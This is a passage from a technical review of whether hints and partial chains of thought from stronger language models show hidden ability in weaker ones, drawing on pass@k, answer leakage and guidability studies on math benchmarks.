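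This result is limited evidence about hints, for two reasons. First, supplying an opening restored variety but did not make the model more accurate than it was in its usual format, where it found a valid solution 28.5% of the time. With the neutral wording that Zhou and Li used for this test, it found one 26.1% of the time with an opening and only 6.0% without, so the wording itself seems to have hurt the model. Second, Countdown solutions are very short, with only 6 to 10 tokens left after the opening, so the model has little room to make mistakes.

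Word problems leave much more to do after the first calculation, but the trained models still completed most solutions. Zhou and Li took first calculations that an untrained model had used and its trained version had dropped, and gave them to the trained version, which completed 85.0% of the solutions on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. A model that has dropped an approach may also still be able to solve the problem without it. For example, one problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many he has now. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model worked backwards from the present number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The trained version never did so in 64 attempts, but it could still solve the problem, and usually wrote an equation instead.

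This mechanism can't explain why LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B start badly, because Jain and Shridhar used versions of them that had only been pretrained. It also doesn't always occur. In the Olmo 3 series, which goes through other kinds of training first, the variety of first calculations stayed roughly the same while accuracy rose.

### What one success in many attempts proves

Researchers disagree about whether pass@k measures latent ability, mostly because of what it would imply about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The paper concludes that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training made it more frequent. Jain and Shridhar argue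 similarly about Mistral-7B that if the right answer turns up in enough samples, the model already had the ability.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) defends pass@k as an indication of what reinforcement learning can reach, because the training can only strengthen solutions that a model samples. On this view, if a model fails in a vast number of attempts, the problem is probably beyond its ability. This makes sense as a guide to training, but pass@k can understate what a model could do from a different starting point. The model never produced a valid solution from Zhou and Li's 28 openings unprompted, yet it could finish more than half the time when given them.

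Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that with numerical answers and a large k, the measure mixes ability with chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, but only 3% within 35. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for this reason. Jain and Shridhar's k of 35 is just outside that range, but the answers to school word problems are much easier to guess than AIME answers, as the quilt problem shows.

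Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. If D of G attempts meet this standard, their measure for a problem is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of D. Suppose that 8 of 64 attempts reach the right answer but only 2 of them reason correctly. Pass@16 is then about 91%, while the stricter measure gives 44%.

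Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k but stayed clearly behind under the stricter measure, even with 1,024 attempts. They read individual solutions and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and another set of easier competition problems, which the base model could solve correctly within a few attempts.

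The stricter measure depends on how the reasoning is judged. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model check each chain several times, and they confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Because the model's verdicts on the same chain sometimes differed, they reported results under three rules, which required at least one check, most checks or all checks to pass. The gap on AIME remained under the strictest rule, so lenient judging is unlikely to have produced it.

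Their finding weakens the claim that training adds nothing new, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) weakens it further. Once a model has solved a problem at least once in a few attempts, more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@k at large k, but it still makes the model produce its most common solutions more often. A trained model's pass@k can therefore fall even if it has learned to reason in new ways.

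For Mistral-7B, the doubt mainly concerns the problems it solved only once or twice in 35 attempts. It solves 40% of GSM8K with greedy decoding, and luck can't plausibly explain most of the rise from there to about 80%. But Jain and Shridhar counted correct answers rather than sound chains of thought, so the share of problems Mistral-7B could solve by sound reasoning is probably somewhat lower than their figure.

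## The view that the hint does part of the work

A hint can raise a model's score without revealing any hidden ability. It leaves the model fewer steps to get wrong, and may contain an idea or a result the model would not have found. On this view, GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B solved the problem about Gene's vacations together, and the correct answer of 44 is weak evidence of what LLaMA 7B can do alone.

Bachmann and colleagues give an example from the 1989 AIME competition in which one line contains nearly all of the difficulty. The problem is to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1 by hand. It becomes easy for anyone who knows that

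n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

With n = 28, the answer is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. A hint that stated the identity in terms of n would pass a leakage check like Jain and Shridhar's, because it doesn't contain 869. But a student who finished the problem from there would show only that they can substitute 28 into a formula.

### How much a missing step is worth

In the simplest version of this view, a hint helps only because it removes a step. As an illustration not taken from any of the papers, suppose that every problem has four independent steps, that the receiver gets each one right with probability q, and that a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The receiver's accuracy without a hint is then q⁴. If the helper supplies a correct first step, three steps remain and accuracy rises to q³.

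LLaMA2-7B's unaided GSM8K score of 10.53% implies that q is about 0.57, and 0.57³ is about 18.5%. A hint that only shortened the problem would therefore raise the model's accuracy by about 8 points. With GPT-4's hints, its accuracy rose to 23.27%.

GSM8K problems vary in length, of course. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) counts the steps in the reference solutions to the test problems: 326 have two steps, 370 have three, 298 have four, 174 have five and 151 have six or more. If wₙ is the share of problems with n steps, then

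unaided accuracy = Σ wₙqⁿ and accuracy with a hint = Σ wₙqⁿ⁻¹,

so the hint divides the receiver's accuracy by q. The table gives both predictions, in per cent, next to the scores that Jain and Shridhar observed with GPT-4's hints.

| Receiver | No hint | Predicted, four steps each | Predicted, actual step counts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 7.50 | 14.3 | 17.7 | 17.84 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.53 | 18.5 | 21.9 | 23.27 |
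| OLMo-7B | 13.64 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 37.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.25 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 49.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 46.55 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 63.45 |
| Phi-3-mini | 76.95 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 80.27 |

Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini gained slightly less than step removal predicts, so step removal alone can account for their improvement. Gemma-2B's score more than doubled, almost exactly as predicted from actual step counts. The same prediction reduces LLaMA2-7B's unexplained gain from 4.8 points to 1.4, which could be chance. The step counts matter most for the weakest models because these models mainly solve short problems, where one equation is a large share of the work.

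Gemma-7B gained at least 5 points more than either prediction, and OLMo-7B at least 12 points more. OLMo-7B may have had trouble with the answer format, which could explain part of its extra gain.

The first step may also have been harder for these two models than the later ones. If the receiver gets the first step right with probability q₁, a correct hint divides its accuracy by q₁, whatever happens afterwards. For OLMo-7B, q₁ would have to be 13.64 / 37.90, or 36%. If three equally hard steps remain, the model would get each of them right 72% of the time. The corresponding figures are 73% and 86% for Gemma-7B. For Mistral-7B they are 81% and 79%, so its first step would be no harder than its later ones.

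q₁ was chosen to make these figures fit, so the fit doesn't confirm the explanation. The steps are plausibly unequal, though. Bachmann and colleagues found sharp rises in potential in AIME solutions, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. If the key step comes third, a first-step hint will help less than the equal-steps model predicts.

Problems also differ in how hard their steps are. Suppose that q is 0.9 on half of the four-step problems and 0.5 on the other half. Accuracy without a hint is then 35.9%, and the simple model predicts that a hint raises it to 46.4%. The correct figure is 42.7%, because the receiver already solves many of the easy problems and still fails most of the hard ones. The predictions in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high. This makes the small gains of Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini less surprising, but it makes the large gains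 of the other two models harder to explain by step removal.

The null model is a special case of the formula used to support the opposite view. That formula, ar + (1 − a)s, becomes ar if a wrong start always leads to failure (s = 0). With a = q and r = q³, the result is q⁴ without a hint and q³ with one. Both sides can therefore accept the same numbers while disagreeing about why the receiver gets the first step wrong. Comparing total scores before and after hints can't settle that disagreement.

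### When steps are harder together

Researchers often predict accuracy on multi-step problems by assuming that the steps are independent, and models often do worse than this predicts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the second needed the answer to the first. If the steps are independent, a model that correctly answers a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second should get S₁ × S₂ of the pairs right. Cheaper models that roughly matched expensive ones on the original questions did significantly worse on the pairs. Each task in *AgentCoMa* (2025) combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic one. Models averaged 51% on the combined tasks, 29 points below their performance on the separate steps.

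If combining steps adds difficulty beyond that of the steps themselves, a hint that removes a step also removes some of that added difficulty. The hint can then help more than the null model predicts without redirecting the receiver to a method it had already learned. A larger gain than predicted, such as Gemma-7B's, is therefore weaker evidence of latent ability than it first appears.

Combining steps can add a lot of difficulty. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking to break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate questions. It tested six models on each intermediate question separately and on the whole problem under three conditions: no help, a roadmap listing the intermediate questions, and the roadmap plus the correct answers to those questions. The models had eight attempts each time. They always had to work out the final step, which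 combined the results into the answer.

The most common failure in all six models was to solve every intermediate question separately but never the whole problem, even when given all the intermediate answers. This happened on 33 to 48% of the problems, or 24 to 37% excluding apparent grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate questions in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts when given both answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

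These shares come from an unusual set of problems, which Wang and colleagues selected because Qwen3-8B-Base had failed each whole problem in eight attempts yet solved each part at least once. But models from other families showed the same pattern. Intermediate results are often not enough to solve a problem, so a model that succeeds after receiving a hint has contributed something too.

### Telling the receiver what to do

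A helper can solve much of a problem without calculating anything. In the quilt problem, it could tell the receiver to find how many years Gene has been taking vacations and then multiply by the number of vacations per year. The receiver would still do all the arithmetic, but would not have to work out what the question requires.

Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this division of labour on GSM8K. They first estimated how often a model gets a single calculation right, then used the number of calculations in each problem to predict its accuracy if arithmetic were its only weakness. LLaMA2-7B got 85.5% of calculations right, which gives a predicted accuracy of 58.3%. Its actual accuracy was 26.8%. (Jain and Shridhar measured 10.53%, but they used the version that had only been pretrained and a different prompt.)

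GPT-4 then wrote a plan for each problem that described the steps but left out the calculations. With these plans, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy rose to 52.4%, closing about four fifths of the gap between its actual and predicted scores. LLaMA2-13B's rose from 38.8% to 64.0%, and even GPT-3.5's rose from 77.3% to 89.2%. The plans outlined the whole solution, so they revealed more of the approach than a first-step hint does, but less of the arithmetic.

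Another result from Qiu and colleagues suggests that LLaMA2-7B mostly lacked good plans, which makes it less likely that it could already plan and GPT-4 only reminded it how. They trained the chat version of LLaMA2-7B to write plans itself, using plans written by GPT-4 as well as ordinary solutions. When it then planned and solved the test problems alone, its accuracy was 31.31%, up from 27.73% before training. That is a gain of less than 4 points, compared with nearly 26 from GPT-4's plans. The training made only two passes through the data, so it may not have brought out everything the model could do.

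Wang and colleagues' roadmaps allow a more direct comparison between information about the approach and intermediate results. The researchers repeated their test on 38 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 that Qwen3-8B had failed. The table shows how many the model solved at least once in eight new attempts.

| Help given | Problems solved, of 38 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 5 |
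| General advice to break the problem down | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 17 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong intermediate answers | 14 |
| Correct roadmap with correct intermediate answers | 15 |

Information about the approach accounts for almost all of the improvement here. Correct intermediate answers added nothing, and wrong ones did little harm. The results for an irrelevant roadmap and for general advice, the two middle rows of the comparison, also make it unlikely that the receiver benefited merely from a longer prompt or a reminder to work in steps.

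Intermediate results mattered more in other tests. On the main set of 354 problems, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning solved 96 without help, 123 with the roadmap, and 140 with both the roadmap and the intermediate answers. In a small trial with ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help, 41.2% with a roadmap, and 88.8% with a roadmap and working helper functions. Those functions are parts of the finished program, so a large gain was to be expected.

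### Copying the answer

A long prefix may help simply because the receiver can copy the answer from it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested this on 100 medical calculation problems. They replaced a model's own reasoning with another model's complete reasoning, then had OpenAI's o4-mini delete the sentences that stated the answer and tested the model again.

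The smallest receiver, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, scored 10% with no reasoning and 13% with its own. Given the full reasoning of QwQ-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, it scored 41%, the same as QwQ-32B itself. With the answer sentences removed from that reasoning, it scored 34%, keeping 24 of the 31 points it had gained over no reasoning. With reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, deleting the answer lowered its score more, from 39% to 26%. Each score could easily be off by 5 points because the set has only 100 problems.

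Deleting the answer sentences doesn't remove all of the helper's work. The remaining text may include every input to the last calculation, and in some cases perhaps the calculation itself. Pal and colleagues also found that models given the same reasoning agreed with each other more often, on wrong answers as well as right ones. This suggests that receivers to some extent follow the text even when it is wrong, so a correct answer after sound reasoning is weaker evidence of what the receiver could have worked out alone.

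### When the receiver first succeeds

An experiment from May 2026 measured how much of a helper's reasoning a receiver needs to see before it can answer. The three helpers were Qwen3-4B, a version of it trained for longer reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b. The four receivers were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each helper solved a problem once, and the researchers cut its chain of thought into ten pieces of roughly equal length. They gave the receiver the first piece, then the first two, and so on up to the complete text.

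The receiver worked from each prefix under two conditions. In one it had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first. It made five attempts under each condition, and a majority vote decided its answer. The researchers also recorded the point of answer leakage, which is the first piece that contained the correct final answer.

On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, when receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the helper's text leaked the answer, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88.11% of their first correct answers came before that point, so most of them could not have been copied.

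The leakage test on AIME searched for the correct number, which can err in both directions. If the answer is 25, the search counts an unrelated 25 in an early calculation as a leak but misses an unfinished expression such as 20 + 5. Accidental matches would make leakage seem to happen too early, which would inflate the 94.5% and lower the 88.11%. Missed expressions would have the opposite effect.

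A receiver can also succeed before leakage without the helper, by solving the problem with an empty prefix. Counting such problems would raise the 88.11% without showing that partial reasoning helped. The figure is good evidence that copying was unnecessary for most of the first successes, but it shouldn't be read as the share of problems on which a hint worked.

The other two benchmarks gave different results when receivers had to answer immediately. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, usually with ten options. Receivers often know something about the subject, and a guess has about a 10% chance of being right, so a correct answer before leakage may have little to do with the helper. The researchers concluded that the receiver's competence mattered more there than on AIME.

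In ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, the solver fills in a table showing, for example, who lives in each house and which phone each person owns. An answer counts only if the whole table is correct. A helper fills in the table gradually, so its text can contain most of the solution long before it states the complete answer. The researchers tracked each table entry separately and found that immediate answers depended on how much of the table the text had already revealed. Checking only whether the text contained the complete answer would miss most of this help.

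When the receiving models could continue reasoning, partial chains of thought raised their accuracy on all three benchmarks. This setup is closer to giving a first-step hint, though the partial chains can be much longer.

### Approaches and intermediate results

To find out what made the early prefixes useful, the researchers looked at AIME problems that a receiver failed with no prefix but solved by continuing the helper's reasoning. They kept only cases in which the answer had not yet appeared, and took the first prefix that led to a correct answer. A judge model sorted these 494 prefixes by their main contribution. It classed 235 (47.57%) as giving an approach, such as a useful way to set up the problem, and 234 (47.37%) as giving a derived result, such as an intermediate equation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear.

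One prefix in the first group came from a problem about a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the pile sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. The helper had explained that a position is losing if both possible moves leave the opponent in a winning one. The receiver still had to work out that the losing sizes are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, and then count them to get 809.

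A prefix in the second group came from a problem about nonnegative integers a, b and c that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. The helper had reduced the second equation to

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

The receiver still had to derive (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0 from this and a + b + c = 300. One of the numbers must therefore be 100, and the remaining step is to count the solutions.

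The labels describe the text of the hints, not what the receiver could do, so they don't justify treating the first group as elicitation and the second as work done by the helper, or concluding that each explains about half of the benefit. The rule about losing positions is standard for games of this kind, so the receiver may have already learned it and needed only a reminder, or it might never have used the rule unprompted. The reduced equation is a real intermediate result, but the algebra behind it is fairly routine, and the helper left the cleverest step to the receiver.

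Whether a hint gives an approach or a result doesn't always show whether the weaker model could have produced it. GPT-4's plans for LLaMA2-7B contained only approaches, yet LLaMA2-7B seems to have been largely unable to write such plans itself. In the toothpaste problem, the hint contained a derived result, 1 + 1 = 2, that the weaker model could surely have calculated.

The exact split isn't very reliable either. The researchers checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 42, an error rate that could easily move the split by several points. Some of the prefixes may also have had no useful effect. A receiver that solves a problem in 30% of its own attempts has about a 16% chance of being right in at least three of five attempts, so it will usually lose the vote with an empty prefix. If it then tries five prefixes that make no difference, it has about a 59% chance of winning at least one vote,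 and the first prefix to succeed would look helpful.

Comparing the helper's contribution with the receiver's unaided attempts would be more informative than sorting the prefixes by type. If the receiver often writes down the rule for the token game but fails when it starts differently, the prefix mostly steered it towards something it could already do. If the rule doesn't appear in hundreds of unaided attempts, the helper probably supplied an idea the receiver would not have found.

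## Whether hints help on problems the receiver cannot solve alone

An average gain from hints can come entirely from problems the receiver already solves some of the time. Suppose a receiver always solves 40 of 100 problems, solves another 30 half the time and never solves the remaining 30. A hint that raises its accuracy on the middle group from 50% to 90% lifts the average from 55% to 67%, even if the receiver still solves none of the last 30. Jain and Shridhar's gains of 3 to 24 points are averages over all of GSM8K and could have arisen this way. Mistral-7B gained 9 points from GPT-4's hints, but it had solved about eight in ten problems at least once in 35 attempts, so the whole gain could have come from problems it could sometimes solve without them.

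Problems that the receiver never solves alone are a better test of the two readings. If the receiver already has the ability but starts badly, a hint should make occasional successes more frequent and do little where there are none. If the hint supplies part of the solution, it should also help on problems the receiver never solves alone, as long as the receiver can do the rest. But a newly solved problem doesn't prove that the helper supplied an idea, because Zhou and Li's Countdown model could finish solutions that it never began by itself.

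### Ten receivers and the problems they failed

Li and Goyal ran this test on ten open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They started with 1,507 mathematics questions and kept, for each receiver, those it had solved at most once in eight attempts. Each receiver continued from the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger helper's reasoning. The helper was DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-235B. Li and Goyal call the receiver's accuracy in this test its guidability.

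They scored each receiver on two sets of problems. The shared set holds the problems that all ten receivers had failed or nearly failed. The individual set holds everything that one particular receiver had failed, including problems that some of the others find easy. The table gives the results for four receivers, in per cent, averaged over the four lengths. (The R1 models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.)

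| Receiver | Guidability, shared set | Guidability, individual set | Individual-set texts that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 8.7 | 35.0 | 21.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 9.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

No receiver scored above 9.2% on the shared set or above 35.0% on its own set. Scores on the individual sets are a poor way to compare receivers. R1-Qwen-1.5B looks more guidable than R1-Qwen-32B only because it fails many easier problems, and on the shared set it scores a third as high. Longer openings helped, though not dramatically, raising R1-Qwen-32B's score from 4.1% with the shortest to 14.2% with the longest.

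Even these scores include some copying. Across all ten receivers, 18.6% of the texts in the individual sets already contained the correct answer. When R1-Qwen-1.5B was given 80% of the helper's reasoning, the text contained the correct answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model was right in only 43.0%. Li and Goyal found that receivers often rejected a correct answer and followed a wrong path. They conclude that correct reasoning from another model does not let a receiver exceed its inherent limits.

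That conclusion fits the shared set much better than the individual sets. Given the first 20% of the helper's reasoning, R1-Llama-8B solved 20.8% of the problems it had failed. The answer appeared in 5.4% of these excerpts, so the model solved at least 15.4% of the problems without an answer to copy.

Li and Goyal also checked whether the unfamiliar style of the helper's reasoning was the obstacle. On problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, it still scored between 98.1 and 99.7% when given a helper's opening. But a model can solve such problems while ignoring the opening, so the check shows that unfamiliar text does no harm on easy problems, but not whether a receiver can use it on hard ones. Problems that the receiver solves about half the time would have been more informative.

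The openings themselves may also have been flawed. Li and Goyal describe the guiding reasoning as correct, but in describing their procedure they don't mention checking that each helper reached the right answer. By the 80% mark, the answer had appeared in only 22.6% of the texts for R1-Qwen-32B. The helpers may have found it late, but if some were heading for a wrong answer, a receiver that followed them faithfully would have failed too.

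Coding scores were much higher. Qwen3-1.7B reached 47.3% on the shared set and 56.4% on its own. To see how much of this came from the text alone, Li and Goyal closed the chain of thought right after the opening, which forced the receiver to answer at once. With 80% of the helper's reasoning, three of the seven receivers did at least as well as when they could keep reasoning, and the other four lost only about 1 to 5 points. Those openings evidently contained most of the program. With only the first 20%, OpenThinker3-1.5B got 29.4% right when it continued the reasoning and 10.4% when it had to answer immediately. Li and Goyal infer that the receivers can't genuinely continue the helper's reasoning, but their results for short openings seem to contradict this, at least for OpenThinker3-1.5B.

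### Problems that only look unsolvable

Li and Goyal do not report any new unaided attempts on the problems they selected, and eight attempts are too few to reliably identify problems a model can't solve. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, it has a 50% chance of succeeding at most once in eight attempts, in which case the problem counts as one it can't solve. Part of the measured guidability is therefore accuracy that the receiver would have had without help.

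Unaided success probably accounts for little of the accuracy on the shared set. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 1.2% on that set with the shortest openings, so its unaided accuracy was no higher than that unless the openings harmed it. A problem was also included only if all ten models had failed to solve it. The individual sets did not have this ten-model filter, so an unaided accuracy of 5% or more on them wouldn't be surprising.

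Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, show that even a strict filter lets through some problems the model can solve alone. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. In new unaided attempts, the same model was right 0.57% of the time, and its estimated chance of at least one success in 16 attempts averaged 7.42%. These rates are low, but if a hint experiment counted every success as an effect of the hint, it would include some that the model could have achieved without it.

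The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) used a looser filter. Its image-and-text model failed all four attempts on about a quarter of roughly 8,000 training problems. Partial solutions reduced this share, and more complete ones reduced it further. However, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time still has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts, which would make the problem look unsolvable.

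### Following the text, right or wrong

A receiver might fail after a good opening because it can't do the rest of the problem or because it doesn't follow the opening. Li and Goyal's companion test bears on the second possibility. They took problems that a model could solve, interrupted the model's reasoning and inserted the beginning of its reasoning about a different problem, introduced by "Wait. Let me think". The model then had to return to the original problem, and they call its success rate recoverability.

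On 200 mathematics problems that all fifteen models in this test had solved in every attempt, average accuracy after the interruption was 74.9%. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would recover. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the five mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Interruptions at the very start did the most damage. R1-Qwen-32B recovered from 21.0% of them, compared with 70.5% of interruptions a fifth of the way through. Models usually begin by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal left R1-Qwen-32B's first paragraph in place, its recovery rate rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. The restatement seems to keep the model on the right problem. A helper's opening presumably restates the right problem too, so this weakness should matter less for hints than for distractions.

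On the hardest problems, the low guidability scores apparently did not come mainly from receivers ignoring inserted text. If they had, the models most easily led astray should have been the easiest to guide. LIMO-32B recovered only 29.3% of the time, so it followed the inserted text more than any other model, but it scored 8.8% for guidability on the shared set. OpenThinker3-7B recovered 85.6% of the time and scored 9.1%.

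Training affects recovery substantially. Li and Goyal distilled small Qwen2.5 models from three teachers, using only correct solutions. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered much less often than those of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, even though their benchmark and guidability scores were similar. A tendency to be distracted can thus pass from teacher to student even when the training solutions all reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning then raised recoverability by 15.3 to 28.9 points and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7. But it also raised benchmark accuracy by 5.4 to 7.6 points, so guidability may have improved only because the students got better at mathematics.

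Kim and colleagues trained a model on the openings of its own wrong solutions, a method called failure-prefix conditioning, and found that resisting bad openings has a drawback. They compared models on 131 questions that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions and, separately, from the first 30% of one of its own correct ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

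| Model | No opening | Wrong opening | Correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained on wrong openings | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Trained on ordinary problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |

After training on wrong openings, the model lost 6.5 points from a wrong opening instead of 12.0, but it also gained only 12.1 points from a correct one instead of 20.0. The smaller gain can't be explained by a more accurate model having less to gain, because the model in the last row was just as accurate without an opening and gained 19.1 points from a correct one.

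A simple model makes sense of this. Suppose the receiver follows an opening with probability f and otherwise works as it would have alone. If it succeeds with probability r when it follows the opening and u when it works alone, the opening changes its accuracy by

f(r − u).

For a bad opening, r is below u, so the change is negative but still proportional to f. A model that follows openings less readily should therefore gain less from good ones and lose less from bad ones, in roughly the same proportion. In Kim and colleagues' test, the gain shrank by 40% and the loss by 46%. The similarity of these reductions isn't proof, because each model continued from its own solutions, so the openings differed. Still, it suggests that a score obtained with a hint depends partly on how readily the receiver follows the text it is given, so two receivers with the same ability could get quite different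 gains from the same hint.

### Why other experiments report larger gains

Several results look far more encouraging than a ceiling of 9.2%. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hint Tuning* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct could solve 23 to 33% of the competition problems it had failed alone when given the openings of reasoning by its sibling, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on five hard problems stayed near zero until the opening was long enough to include a key step, such as the mention of a useful lemma, and then jumped. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning that Travels* that 88.11% of first successes on AIME came before the helper's text gave the answer. The roadmaps of Wang and colleagues raised the number of AIME problems that Qwen3-8B solved from 2 to 17 of 38.

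These experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | Problems | What the receiver saw | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Goyal | Solved at most once in eight attempts | 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning | Average accuracy per attempt |
| Fan and colleagues | Three competitions | Openings of increasing length | A correct answer at any length |
| Setlur and colleagues | Five hard problems | Openings of a correct solution | Accuracy at each length |
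| Cheng and colleagues | AIME, where the helper was right and the receiver succeeded at least once | One to ten tenths of the helper's reasoning | The first correct majority vote |
| Wang and colleagues | 38 AIME problems that the receiver had failed | A list of intermediate questions | At least one success in eight attempts |

How success is counted can make the same performance look poor or impressive. With an average accuracy of 9.2% per attempt, the receiver could solve anywhere from 9 to 54% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, depending on how evenly its successes are spread across them. Qwen3-8B solved 17 of 38 problems (45%) with a roadmap. The two results may therefore be much closer than they seem, even before accounting for the difference in problems.

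Fan and colleagues' count is even more generous, because the receiver gets another chance with each length of opening. With one attempt at each of 25 lengths and a 5% chance of success each time, it would succeed at least once 72% of the time. Their results show signs of this kind of luck, since for 68 to 75% of the problems, a receiver that succeeded with one opening could fail with a longer one. Fan and colleagues infer that a few pivotal passages matter and that later ones can distract. That may be partly right, but random success would produce the same pattern.

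Cheng and colleagues' 88.11% covers only cases with at least one success, so it doesn't depend on how many other problems the receivers failed.

The difficulty of the problems clearly matters, and the best evidence comes from Li and Goyal. With the same helpers and the same way of counting, R1-Llama-8B scored 35.0% on its individual set but only 8.7% on the shared set, which consists of problems that other models of similar strength also fail. Some of that drop may be due to less leakage or fewer lucky successes, but it is still a reason not to compare scores from different sets of "unsolvable" problems.

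An opening's content seems to matter more than its length. In Setlur and colleagues' five problems, an opening that stopped just short of the key step was nearly useless. Averaging over many problems, each with its key step in a different place, would turn these sudden gains into a slow rise like the one Li and Goyal found. The openings were also unusually suitable for the receiver, because Setlur and colleagues mainly took them from correct solutions they got by repeatedly sampling the receiver itself. The receiver could therefore already solve the problems, though extremely rarely, and the text was in its own style.

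van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, compared two ways of revealing part of a correct solution after removing the final answer. Showing the first part of the solution did little until most of it was visible. Showing the whole solution with random words hidden helped steadily as more words appeared. With half the words hidden, a receiver still sees fragments of the last steps, which an opening of the same length leaves out completely. A test that uses only openings may therefore underestimate what a partial solution can do.

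They also tested a series of pretrained models called Delphi on GSM8K. Except for those trained with the most computation, the models scored between 0.5 and 2% unaided, and no more than 12% when given the entire solution except for the answer. Even a nearly complete solution can fail to help if the receiver can't understand it or carry out the last step. Delphi models have had no training in following instructions, so the reasoning models that Li and Goyal tested should be better at this.

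The choice of helper is a less likely explanation for the low ceiling. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had two small models continue from partial reasoning by twelve larger ones, and ranked the larger models by how well the small ones did. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two of Li and Goyal's three helpers, ranked third and fourth, so their receivers had fairly good partial reasoning to work from. More accurate helpers tended to be somewhat less useful, and the most accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh. The ranking was broadly similar when Roytburg and colleagues left out openings that contained the answer.

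A helper that suits one receiver may not suit another. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B continued partial solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. It scored 63.8% when given 75% of a solution by Gemma-3-4B, and 50.1% when given the same share of a solution by Llama-3.1-70B. The paper attributes such differences to compatible architecture and style. These two results suggest that neither a shared model family nor size determines whether a helper is compatible.

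The receiver's instructions differ too. Qu and colleagues put the partial solution in the prompt and told the receiver to study it, work out what it had already established and continue from there, whereas Li and Goyal inserted the helper's words into the receiver's own thinking without explanation. Qu and colleagues also looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one success, so every problem for which they found such an opening is guaranteed some success. For other problems, no opening they tried worked, even with these advantages.

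The evidence so far suggests that partial solutions let receivers solve some problems they almost never solve alone, particularly when the hint includes the decisive step. Partial solutions help much less on problems that a whole range of similar models fail to solve, where the receiver probably lacks more than a single step. Neither finding supports the idea that receivers generally have the full ability and need only a better start.

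### An experiment that would separate the explanations

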